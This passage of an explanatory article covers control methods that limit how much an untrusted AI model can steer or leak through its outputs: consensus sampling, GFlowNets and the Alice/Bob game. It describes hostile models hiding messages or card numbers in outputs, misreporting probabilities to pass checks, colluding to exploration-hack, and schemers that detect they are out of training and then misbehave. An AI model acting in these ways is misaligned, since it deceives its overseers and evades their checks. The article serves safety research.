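| Schedule X | 2% | 4% | 6% | 3% | 4% | 75% |
| Schedule Y | 2% | 4% | 90% | 3% | 32% | 9.4% |

Each try has a 4% chance of drawing schedule X and a 75% chance of accepting it if drawn, so it delivers X with a probability of 3%. For Y, the chances are 32% and 9.4%, which also give 3%. Model 3 makes Y come up eight times as often as X, but the acceptance rule exactly offsets this.

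### Why the limit holds

The same cancellation happens for every answer y. In one try, the chance of delivering y is

(average of all k) × (average of the s smallest) / (average of all k) = average of the s smallest.

Now take the s safest models. Their probabilities for y can't average less than the s smallest do, so a try delivers y with at most the average probability that these s models give it. Adding this up over a set U of unsafe answers shows that one try delivers an unsafe answer with at most the average risk of the s safest models, where a model's risk is its own chance of producing an answer in U. With up to R tries, the total is at most R times as large:

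risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

As with the 2^b bound, U can be any set, known or unknown. A quantilizer gives a similar limit, but people have to supply a trusted distribution themselves.

The limit of log2(R + 1) bits on what the untrusted models can control comes from a thought experiment. Someone who knows which s models are trusted makes R draws, each from a randomly chosen trusted model. An adversary then goes through the draws in order and accepts each one with a probability equal to the sum of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the sum of the probabilities the s trusted models assign to it. This ratio is never more than 1. Each draw produces a given answer y with the trusted models' average probability for y. Multiplying that average by the ratio gives the average of the s smallest probabilities, so the chance of drawing and accepting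 y is the same as in the real method.

The two procedures therefore produce the same results equally often. In the imagined procedure, the untrusted models only affect which of the R draws the adversary accepts, if any. There are R + 1 options, so the limit is 2.3 bits per question when R is 4. When R is 3, it is exactly two bits per question, which equals Dalrymple's tentative budget for a day. Kalai and colleagues prove the same limit for maximal leakage, even if the secret is related to the question. The limit applies only to leakage beyond what the trusted models would reveal by themselves.

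### One hostile model in the workshop

Suppose two trusted models give each of the N accepted orders the same probability, 1/N, and a hostile third model puts all its probability on orders with C first. For an order with C first, the two smallest probabilities are both 1/N. For any other order, they are 0 and 1/N, so their average is half as large. One try therefore produces an order with C first 10% of the time, an order without C first 45% of the time, and nothing 45% of the time. With up to four tries, C goes first on 17% of mornings and the workshop gets no schedule on 4%.

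The hostile model can't do better than this, although the general limits are looser. R times the base rate would be 40%, and a free choice among four trusted draws would put C first on 34% of mornings. The hostile model reaches 34% if the workshop has only two models and trusts one of them, because it can then veto any randomly drawn order by giving that order a probability of zero.

Even with two trusted models, a hostile model can still shift common outcomes enough to send a message. To signal to the competitor across the street whether C is in financial trouble, it can put all its probability on orders with C before D, or on orders with D before C. Two-thirds of the delivered schedules will then have the order it chose. The competitor guesses right 67% of the time from one schedule, and about 96% of the time by going with the majority of 25 schedules. Rare accidents are much easier to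 limit, since the hostile model can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million accident to at most about two in a million each morning.

This workshop doesn't need consensus sampling, because the foreman's cards would put C first on exactly 10% of mornings. The method is for tasks where nobody can draw fairly from the accepted set but several models can produce good answers.

Kalai and colleagues first explain the idea with a simpler rule, the pointwise median, which gives each answer the median of the models' probabilities and then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the workshop, the median is 1/N for every order, whatever the hostile model does, so C would get its fair 10%. In general, if most of the models are safe, the median lies between the smallest and largest probabilities that the safe models give. Kalai and colleagues prefer consensus sampling because they know of no efficient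 way to draw from the median distribution. The median's guarantee also depends on a safe majority and on how much the safe models overlap, but the R-times limit does not.

### How often the method refuses

The overlap of a group of models measures how much their probabilities agree. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smallest probability that any model in the group gives that answer. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models that never give the same answer have an overlap of 0.

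If two of three models are safe, the second-smallest probability for an answer is never below the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, whatever the third model does. The average of the two smallest is therefore at least half that smaller safe probability. Summed over all answers, this means each try succeeds with probability at least half the overlap. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, the overlap is 0.2, so each try succeeds at least 10% of the time and the method refuses after R tries with probability at most 0.9^R.

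| Tries (R) | Highest refusal rate | Most that any risk can multiply | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 66% | 4 times | 2.3 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 times | 3.5 |
| 22 | 10% | 22 times | 4.5 |
| 44 | 1% | 44 times | 5.5 |

For larger groups, the refusal bound requires most of the models to be safe. If *a* of the *k* models are unsafe, the bound is calculated from the largest overlap among any *a* + 1 of the safe ones, divided by *s*. Kalai and colleagues also prove that any rule that refuses less often must weaken the worst-case guarantee.

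A later paper, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), changes the method so that it never refuses. In the paper's simulations, the original method refused 72–83% of the time. If all R tries fail, the new version picks one of the rejected answers. This adds a term to the risk bound, equal to the chance that all R tries fail multiplied by the chance that the answer picked afterwards is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible, but that is true only if the models overlap enough. If each try succeeds one time in 10,000, a hundred tries all fail 99% of the time. The original method would then refuse, which is inconvenient but protects people when the models disagree. The new version instead returns an answer without the original guarantee.

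### A synthetic test and a hidden card number

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments, each with three sources, two of them safe. In the first, the answers were strings of 64 bits. One safe source made each bit a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the other made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52, which gives the two an overlap of about 0.87. The third source put a hidden message of 1 to 16 bits in secretly chosen positions and made each remaining bit a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The researchers ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each R from 1 to 5.

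As the theory predicts, the method suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones, and it refused less often as R increased. It could barely suppress a one-bit message, because a random string already contains the right bit half the time.

The second experiment used images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that builds images from tokens. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", the hostile source hid an invented 20-digit credit card number (67 bits) in its images. These images looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of them. A random choice among the three sources would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one try to 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

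Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check because the hostile source was easy to catch. For a given prompt and key, it always produced the same image. The ordinary sources gave that image almost no probability, so the method was almost certain to reject the image. The two ordinary sources were also the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, while two independently trained models would overlap far less.

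The refusal rate of zero was partly luck. With two identical safe sources and a third that gives their images no probability, each try succeeds half the time, so all four tries should fail in one run out of 16, or about two out of 30. The experiment is also weak evidence by itself, much weaker than the theorem, because finding no hidden numbers in 30 runs leaves a 95% confidence interval for their rate that goes up to 12%.

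The theorem assumes that the reported probabilities are genuine. The hiding scheme is designed so that, without the key, its images are practically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. If the hostile source reported the ordinary model's probabilities but secretly used the key to choose its images, all three numbers would be equal, the method would accept every image, and a third of the images would contain a card number. Trusted code therefore has to sample the images from each model's own probabilities, as in the seed check by Rinberg and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues exclude models that misreport their probabilities from their analysis.

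### Long answers have little overlap

The main obstacle is that even harmless models may almost never agree on a long text. Suppose a text has 100 places where a comma is optional. One model uses a comma 60% of the time and another 40%, and each makes every choice independently. The overlap between the two models' probability distributions is 0.8 for a single comma, but only about 0.04 for all 100. With 1,000 places, it is below one in a billion.

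Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model's choices may depend on its earlier ones. A model that has left out commas so far will probably keep leaving them out. If each model made the choice once and stuck to it, the overlap would stay at 0.8 however long the text was. But independently trained models also differ in content, order and emphasis, and Kalai and colleagues accept that current models may overlap exponentially little on long answers.

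One way around this is to combine the models token by token, as Vyas and colleagues did with two models trained on separate halves of a dataset. They took the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible next token and rescaled the results. Rescaling can raise a token's probability, but the limit on this increase averaged 0.228 bits per token for models with 350 million parameters and 0.508 for smaller ones. Over 500 tokens, even the lower figure adds up to more than 100 bits. That can be acceptable for copyright, because as a passage gets longer, the chance of reproducing it by accident falls much faster than the limit grows, but it would be ample for a hidden message.

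Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, use the same idea to remove unwanted traits during training. They train one copy of a model on each of several datasets, combine the copies token by token, and train a fresh model on the resulting text. In one test, both copies learned to end their answers with a joke, but filtered numbers also gave one a hidden preference for pandas and the other a hidden preference for eagles. The fresh model kept the jokes, while the combination suppressed the animal preferences. Averaging the copies would not have worked as well, because an average keeps part of whatever a single copy adds. Agreement can therefore remove a preference that is not visible in the data, but this method lacks the R-times guarantee for whole answers.

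### When the trusted models share a flaw

The bound multiplies the risk of the safest s models, so it helps only if that risk is tiny. Kalai gave the example of models that users can trick into unsafe answers 5% of the time, and multiplying that by 10 gives a useless limit of 50%. Ordinary security flaws in AI-written code are even more common, so the method is better suited to deliberately planted back doors, which an honest model would almost never write by accident.

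Setting s too high also breaks the guarantee. If the workshop assumes two safe models but has only one, the average risk of the safest two includes a hostile model and could be as high as 50%, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using several is less of a safeguard than it may seem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated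 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

These studies are about mistakes, many of which a good check would reject, not hidden preferences among correct answers. But the same training data and habits could produce both. If all three of the workshop's models had learned from old schedules that put C first, they would agree on that order, and consensus sampling would readily return such schedules.

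People can choose models that differ more from one another. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of texts from 38 models by how well a program could compress them together. They compared the models' errors on ten sets of test questions, using a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance. The pairs with the most similar texts scored 0.167 and those with the least similar texts scored 0.086, so choosing models with less similar texts roughly halved the agreement beyond chance but didn't eliminate it.

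Greater differences between models also tend to reduce the overlap in their answers, which leads to more refusals. The workshop needs models that are different enough not to share a hidden preference but similar enough to produce the same schedules. Nobody has shown how to get both for long answers, and trying it with today's models would usually end in an "I don't know" refusal.

### Tasks with short answers

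Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap on tasks with tightly constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and factual identifications. The safe models should also nearly always agree on the answer. If they output yes 99.9% of the time, four tries can raise the chance of a no to at most 0.4%. If they are evenly split, a hostile model can determine the answer in many cases, as it did with the order of C and D.

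The method is least useful for the problems where people most want a powerful AI. If only one of three models can find a proof, the other two give that proof a probability of practically zero, and the method won't output it. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because the only model that can find the proof could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual EC, the standard random number generator with the trapdoor, which they say looked like the most elegant design at the time.

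One proposal is to build answers around a small model that is too weak to hide anything. Larger models could give it short hints, or judge whether its finished answer is good enough. This would increase overlap because the small model writes every answer. However, the larger models would still choose the hints, so the length of the hints needs a limit. A small model may also be unable to finish a hard proof even with good hints.

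Normalization can also help, because merging equivalent answers never reduces overlap and often increases it. Suppose one trusted model always lists the workshop's identical jobs F to J alphabetically and the other always lists them in reverse. The two models never produce the same schedule, so their overlap is zero, even if they agree completely about the five customers. If both must list F to J alphabetically, they can produce the same schedule.

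## Can a model be trained not to exploit its freedom?

Most of the remedies so far leave the AI as it is and restrict what it can deliver. Developers could instead train the model to choose evenly among the answers the verifier accepts. This would help most with large programs and research advice, where perhaps only the AI can find acceptable answers.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers but not for varying them. If all 1.8 million accepted schedules in the ten-job workshop earn the same reward, a model that always returns the same one scores as well as a model that picks among them at random. Developers can change this by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's answers are. Entropy is highest, at log2 N bits, when all N accepted answers are equally likely.

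A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. If accepted answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would draw uniformly from the accepted set.

The network builds an answer step by step. When it fills the workshop's time slots in order, each partial schedule has a "flow" equal to the total reward of all the complete schedules it could lead to. Of the 1,814,400 accepted orders, 362,880 start with A, 181,440 with each of the jobs C to J, and none with B. The network picks each step in proportion to the flows, so it puts A first 20% of the time, C first 10% of the time, and never puts B first. If it has put C first, it puts A second with a probability of 2/9. Choosing every step this way makes all the accepted orders equally likely.

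The workshop can calculate its flows exactly, but nobody can count the working programs that begin with a given line, so a neural network has to estimate the flows for programs. Training corrects the estimates until the flow into each partial answer equals the flow out of it, and the flow into each finished answer equals its reward. *Unexploitable search* notes that a perfectly trained network would have no room for hidden information, because the rewards alone would determine how often each answer comes up.

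Sampling in proportion to reward works badly when quality varies. Suppose one excellent program gets a reward of 1 and a million poor ones get 0.01 each. The poor programs have a total reward of 10,000, so the network produces the excellent one about once in 10,000 attempts. Developers can raise all the rewards to the fifth power, which cuts the poor programs' total to 0.0001. But this also concentrates the probability on fewer answers and makes small differences in score matter much more.

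### Distance from the centre of all correct behaviours

Dalrymple hopes to bound the KL divergence between a system's behaviour and the average of all correct behaviours, and he suggested GFlowNets, supplied with certified random numbers, as the way to reach that bound. More exactly, he measures from the Fréchet mean of the correct behaviours, the point with the smallest average distance to them under a suitable measure of distance. If that measure is the KL divergence, the Fréchet mean of a set of probability distributions is their ordinary average. In the workshop, where each accepted schedule is one correct behaviour, this is the uniform distribution over accepted schedules.

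Such a bound would cap what the model can transmit. Suppose the model knows a secret z and draws its answer from a distribution P_z that depends on it. For any fixed distribution Q,

average of KL(P_z, Q) over all z = I + KL(P, Q),

where P is the average of the distributions P_z and I is the mutual information between the secret and the answer. The last term is never negative, so I is at most the average distance from Q. If people can show that the model always stays within two bits of the centre, it transmits at most two bits per answer on average. As the damaging schedule showed, though, a small average can hide a rare but serious effect.

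Dalrymple had not worked out the details. He said the result might be a "probably approximately correct" estimate, which is very likely, but not certain, to be correct within some margin.

A commenter replied that eliminating the leakage entirely would probably make the computing time grow without limit, because such methods usually multiply the time by something like log(1/ε), where ε is the leakage they still allow. The commenter guessed that developers could in practice keep leakage to about one bit per sentence. A thousand sentences could then leak 1,000 bits, so the guarantee might rule out the theft of a gigabyte but not of anything much smaller.

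The formula itself supports a more hopeful conclusion. If the time grew like log(1/ε), each halving of the leakage would add the same amount of time, and ten halvings would reduce the leakage to about one bit per thousand sentences. It could not reach zero, but it might fall to two bits a day. However, the formula was only the commenter's rule of thumb, and nobody has shown that it holds for a model that writes programs.

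### Varying what does not matter

Pfau and colleagues have two objections to entropy-based training. They expect that finding the best possible policy is intractable in most cases, so a guarantee that holds only at the optimum would rarely apply to the models that training produces. A model that falls short of the optimum can also increase its entropy without becoming safer, for example by varying variable names.

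Suppose a program has 40 variables with eight suitable names each, and the only choice that matters is whether it stores passwords securely. The names allow 120 bits of entropy, and the password storage allows one. A model that always stores passwords insecurely but picks names at random reaches 120 of the 121 bits, or more than 99% of the maximum.

In the workshop, a model that always puts C first and randomizes everything else scores 17.5 of 20.8 bits, or 84%. If the lines of text can also appear in any order, its score rises to 92%. Normalizing the answers by sorting both the lines and the identical jobs lowers its score to 76%, which increases the penalty for favouritism. But nobody can remove all the trivial variation in a large program this way.

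Current training methods also tend to make models more predictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested language models on games such as rock paper scissors and hide and seek, in which an opponent can exploit any pattern in a player's choices. Alignment training, which turns a "base" model into a helpful and harmless assistant, generally made models easier to exploit. A model can use a random number generator to pick a move in rock paper scissors, but that doesn't help it choose randomly among programs it can't list.

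### Alice, Bob and the secret label

Pfau and colleagues propose a zero-sum game instead, an idea they credit to Dalrymple. Alice is the model that answers people's questions, and Bob is her opponent in training. Each round has four steps:

1. Bob sees the question and secretly chooses a classifier, which labels every possible answer either "evil" or "not evil".
2. Alice gives an answer.
3. If Bob's classifier labels her answer "not evil", Alice wins.
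4. If it labels her answer "evil", Bob has to produce an answer with a similar score that it labels "not evil". He wins if he can, and Alice wins if he can't.

Bob can call anything evil, whether or not it does harm, but the last step keeps him from winning by calling everything evil. The aim is to make Alice vary her answers so widely that they advance no hidden objective, without anyone having to know what her objective is.

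Suppose only four schedules pass the workshop's check one morning, and they put A, C, D and E first, respectively. Bob's best classifiers clear one schedule and call the other three evil, because he then wins whenever Alice gives one of those three. The table assumes that Bob has learned Alice's habits over many rounds and clears the schedule she is least likely to give.

| How often Alice gives each schedule | Rounds that Alice wins |
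| --- | --- |
| C always | 0% |
| C 70%, the others 10% each | 10% |
| C 40%, the others 20% each | 20% |
| All four 25% | 25% |

If Bob clears the schedule Alice is least likely to give, she wins only as often as she gives it, so she does best by making all four equally likely. Bob also has to clear each schedule equally often. If he cleared C's schedule in 40% of rounds, Alice could give it every time and win 40%. When both choose evenly, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

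The proof for N equally good answers has the same structure. For each classifier in any mix Bob might use, we can pick one good answer that it clears. A classifier that clears no good answer is useless to Bob, because it leaves him nothing to offer in step 4. The probabilities of the picks add up to 1 across the N answers, so at least one answer has probability 1/N or more. Alice can give that answer every time and win at least that often. Bob can hold her to exactly 1/N only by clearing one answer at a time, and each equally often.

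With unlimited computing power, the game leads to the same uniform distribution as perfect entropy-based training, as Pfau and colleagues acknowledge. But it provides very little training signal. An Alice who chooses evenly among all 1.8 million schedules wins one round in 1.8 million, and an Alice who always puts C first wins none against Bob's best reply, so telling them apart would take millions of rounds.

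### Is half of the answers enough?

Pfau and colleagues start with the modest goal that no more than half of Alice's answers be bad. They assume "symmetric solutions", meaning that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar visible reward. This would be true if every bad program were a good one with a few subtle flaws that someone could remove without lowering its score much. They conclude that at least half of Alice's answers would be good if she chose evenly.

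That conclusion needs the stronger assumption that each bad answer can be paired with a different good one. Suppose four programs pass the tests: a secure one and three copies of it, each with a different security hole. Each bad program is one repair away from the good one, so the weaker assumption holds, but choosing among the four with equal probability gives a bad program 75% of the time. This case may well be common, since there are usually many ways to break a secure program.

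### Short prompts as classifiers

Pfau and colleagues expect the game to do better than an entropy bonus if Bob has far fewer classifiers to choose from. They suggest that he write a short prompt. A base model then computes the probability of Alice's answer with and without the prompt, and the answer counts as evil if the prompt makes it less likely.

In the workshop, Bob might write "D runs first", which makes a schedule evil if it starts with any other job. Suppose he has nine such prompts, one for each job that can go first. Alice does best by putting each of the nine jobs first equally often, and she then wins one round in nine, which is often enough to learn from. C's share of mornings would be 11%, close to the fair 10%. But A's share would fall from 20% to 11%, because the game evens out whatever the prompts describe, not the accepted schedules. Whoever decides which prompts Bob may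 use therefore influences the result.

Short prompts have the advantage of leaving out irrelevant details. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of a program's variables, so Alice gains nothing by renaming them. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length. If the length of the necessary prompts grows only with the logarithm of program length, the number of possible prompts grows much more slowly. Pfau and colleagues say that training could then converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on tokens.

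This works only if short prompts can pick out every kind of harmful answer. That is plausible for "puts C first" or "doesn't check the user's password", but much less so for a hidden message, because a secret code is as arbitrary as a renaming of variables. If the workshop's AI adds a secret number to its message each morning, no short prompt can describe the pattern, so Bob can't penalize Alice for it. Pfau and colleagues explicitly set aside the version of the problem about information channels. The game therefore also needs normalization or some other limit on messages.

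Bob also has to try to win. If he is a model with the same hidden aims as Alice, he can avoid the prompts that would expose her. Pfau and colleagues warn that the two might collude to "exploration hack", meaning they avoid trying the behaviour that training would otherwise reinforce.

### Would the game spoil an honest model?

Ryan Greenblatt, co-author of the 2023 study of paraphrasing, argued in the comments on *Unexploitable search* that the game could make a well-behaved model worse. Suppose Bob has only two prompts, "secure code" and "insecure code". If Bob always used the first, Alice would always write secure code and win every round. So he also uses the second, which labels secure programs evil, and answers her secure program with an insecure one that passes the same tests. At equilibrium, Alice and Bob each use both options half the time. A model that would have written secure code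 95% of the time now does so only 50% of the time, and Greenblatt saw no way to reduce the harm from half the time to almost never.

The first reply was that an answer drawn in proportion to reward should almost always be harmless, so an honest model would already be near the equilibrium. Greenblatt answered that this assumes an even spread over all answers, which the restricted prompts were supposed to replace. That seems right, because with two prompts the equilibrium is an even split between them, however few of the accepted programs are insecure.

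A longer reply pointed out that only a small fraction of Bob's prompts would concern safety. Against an honest Alice, Bob would mostly ask for harmless things she rarely does, such as basing a research proposal on a particular paper. Against an Alice with a hidden aim, he would pick prompts that clear answers which don't serve it. She would then have trouble pursuing the same aim from one question to the next. The reply distinguished three levels of safety, from weakest to strongest:

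- **No mode collapse:** Alice's answers cover almost all the reasonable options instead of a few favourites.
- **Low correlation between side objectives:** Some answers may do harm, but Alice can't make them all serve the same hidden aim.
- **High stakes:** The total probability of harmful answers of any kind is low.

The reply's author expected the game to reach the lower two levels, because an answer that satisfies many prompts at once is hard or impossible to find. For back doors in code, the author doubted that the game could reach the highest level and acknowledged that this doubt was basically Greenblatt's objection.

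How much the concession matters depends on the task. Low correlation is enough for the workshop, because having C in front harms people over a year but not on a single morning. It hardly helps a bank if its programs each contain a different security hole rather than the same one, because an attacker needs only one hole.

### Staying close to what people would write

Greenblatt preferred to keep the model close to human behaviour. People continue answers that an AI has begun, as effectively and safely as they can. Developers train a second model to imitate these continuations, then penalize the main model according to its KL divergence from the imitator. If careful programmers would write secure code in 95% of cases, the penalty pulls the model towards writing secure code 95% of the time, rather than 50%.

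*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains why people should continue the AI's answers instead of writing their own from scratch. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training to protect hidden aims. Suppose developers train a schemer to imitate complete human answers to 1% of tasks and let it do the other 99% on its own. Partway through a long answer, it may spot a mistake that no human would have made. For example, a model trained on functions that are exactly 100 lines long may often get the length wrong but can easily count the lines afterward. The schemer can then infer that it wrote the text itself and that this isn't a training example, so it can safely misbehave for the rest of the answer.

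If people sometimes continue text that the AI began, the AI can no longer take its own mistakes as proof that training is over. The write-up suggests pieces of around 200 words for models like those of its time, and shorter ones when the text is obviously not human. Developers can choose the length by training models to distinguish human text from AI text, then using pieces too short for those models to classify with confidence. The write-up conjectures that people would need to help with 1% of a billion tasks, and that the AI would then fail on purpose at most about once in ten million tasks. It assumes that a small number of bad actions cannot cause a catastrophe. After discussion in the comments, the write-up acknowledged that the method is very close to DAgger, an established technique for training models to imitate experts.

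Cohen, Hutter and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that penalizing a model for departing from an imitator doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the person being imitated. In unfamiliar situations, the imitator is uncertain what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. If it gives such an action one chance in a thousand, the main model can take that action with a penalty of only 10 bits, whereas the penalty measured against the real person would be infinite. A model trained for reward can learn to seek out these situations. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which would prevent this but take more human time.

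A human standard also includes human habits, so a model trained to imitate ordinary human code would reproduce many of its security flaws. In his version, Greenblatt asks people to be careful, but he doesn't ask them to notice what they don't know.

The main objection in the reply to Greenblatt was that human ability limits the method, which also needs a steady supply of human continuations. Pfau and colleagues want a method for AI systems that do advanced AI research, and don't want to assume that enough capable people will be available. The write-up of Greenblatt's ideas accepts part of this objection, since imitation can't discover new ways of reasoning and developers may need reinforcement learning for high performance.

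A model trained with a penalty can still do better than the imitator, though. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports that searching for good moves while staying close to an imitated human policy made chess and Go programs stronger than pure imitation and better at predicting human moves. Stronger moves are often ones that good players at least consider. But as with a quantilizer, getting answers that people would almost never write requires a looser limit, which leaves more room for steering.

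The two sides did not settle which method is better. In the reply, the points of comparison were how many human demonstrations Greenblatt's method needs and how long each method takes to correct a model that starts out badly. For example, if the model's first piece of code imports an insecure package, the person who continues the code has to work around it. Greenblatt also suggested combining penalties for several features that tend to go with harmful answers, an approach that would not require a game.

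### The test that nobody has published

A commenter asked how close the game was to restraining a mildly superhuman system. The author replied that this is hard to measure, but described an experiment that would be convincing. Researchers would first train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it further on the game. The author would be fairly confident that the method is useful if the model's rate of vulnerable code returned to the normal baseline after a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of bad examples it had seen.

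The experiment would address Greenblatt's objection if researchers also trained an untampered model on the game and checked whether its code got worse. They would need to hide the type of vulnerability from whoever chooses Bob's prompts, since in practice nobody knows what to look for. Even if the training fully succeeded, it would only return the model to its baseline, and ordinary models already write a lot of insecure code.

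Nobody appears to have published results from this experiment, or from any other test of the game, in 2025 or 2026. Pfau and colleagues said they would soon publish a possible evaluation protocol and datasets, and suggested comparing the game with entropy penalties. Dalrymple had hoped to fund an experiment on GFlowNets by the end of 2025, modelled on work with "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers train to misbehave when they receive a certain signal. No results from that experiment seem to have appeared either.

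Theoretical work has not filled the gap. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) gives efficient methods for games with an enormous number of strategies, but it assumes that only a small, unknown group of them earns high rewards. That assumption fails in the workshop, where half of all possible orders earn the full reward and the difficulty is choosing evenly among them. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, lists as an open problem whether theory can limit what AI systems encode in their outputs.
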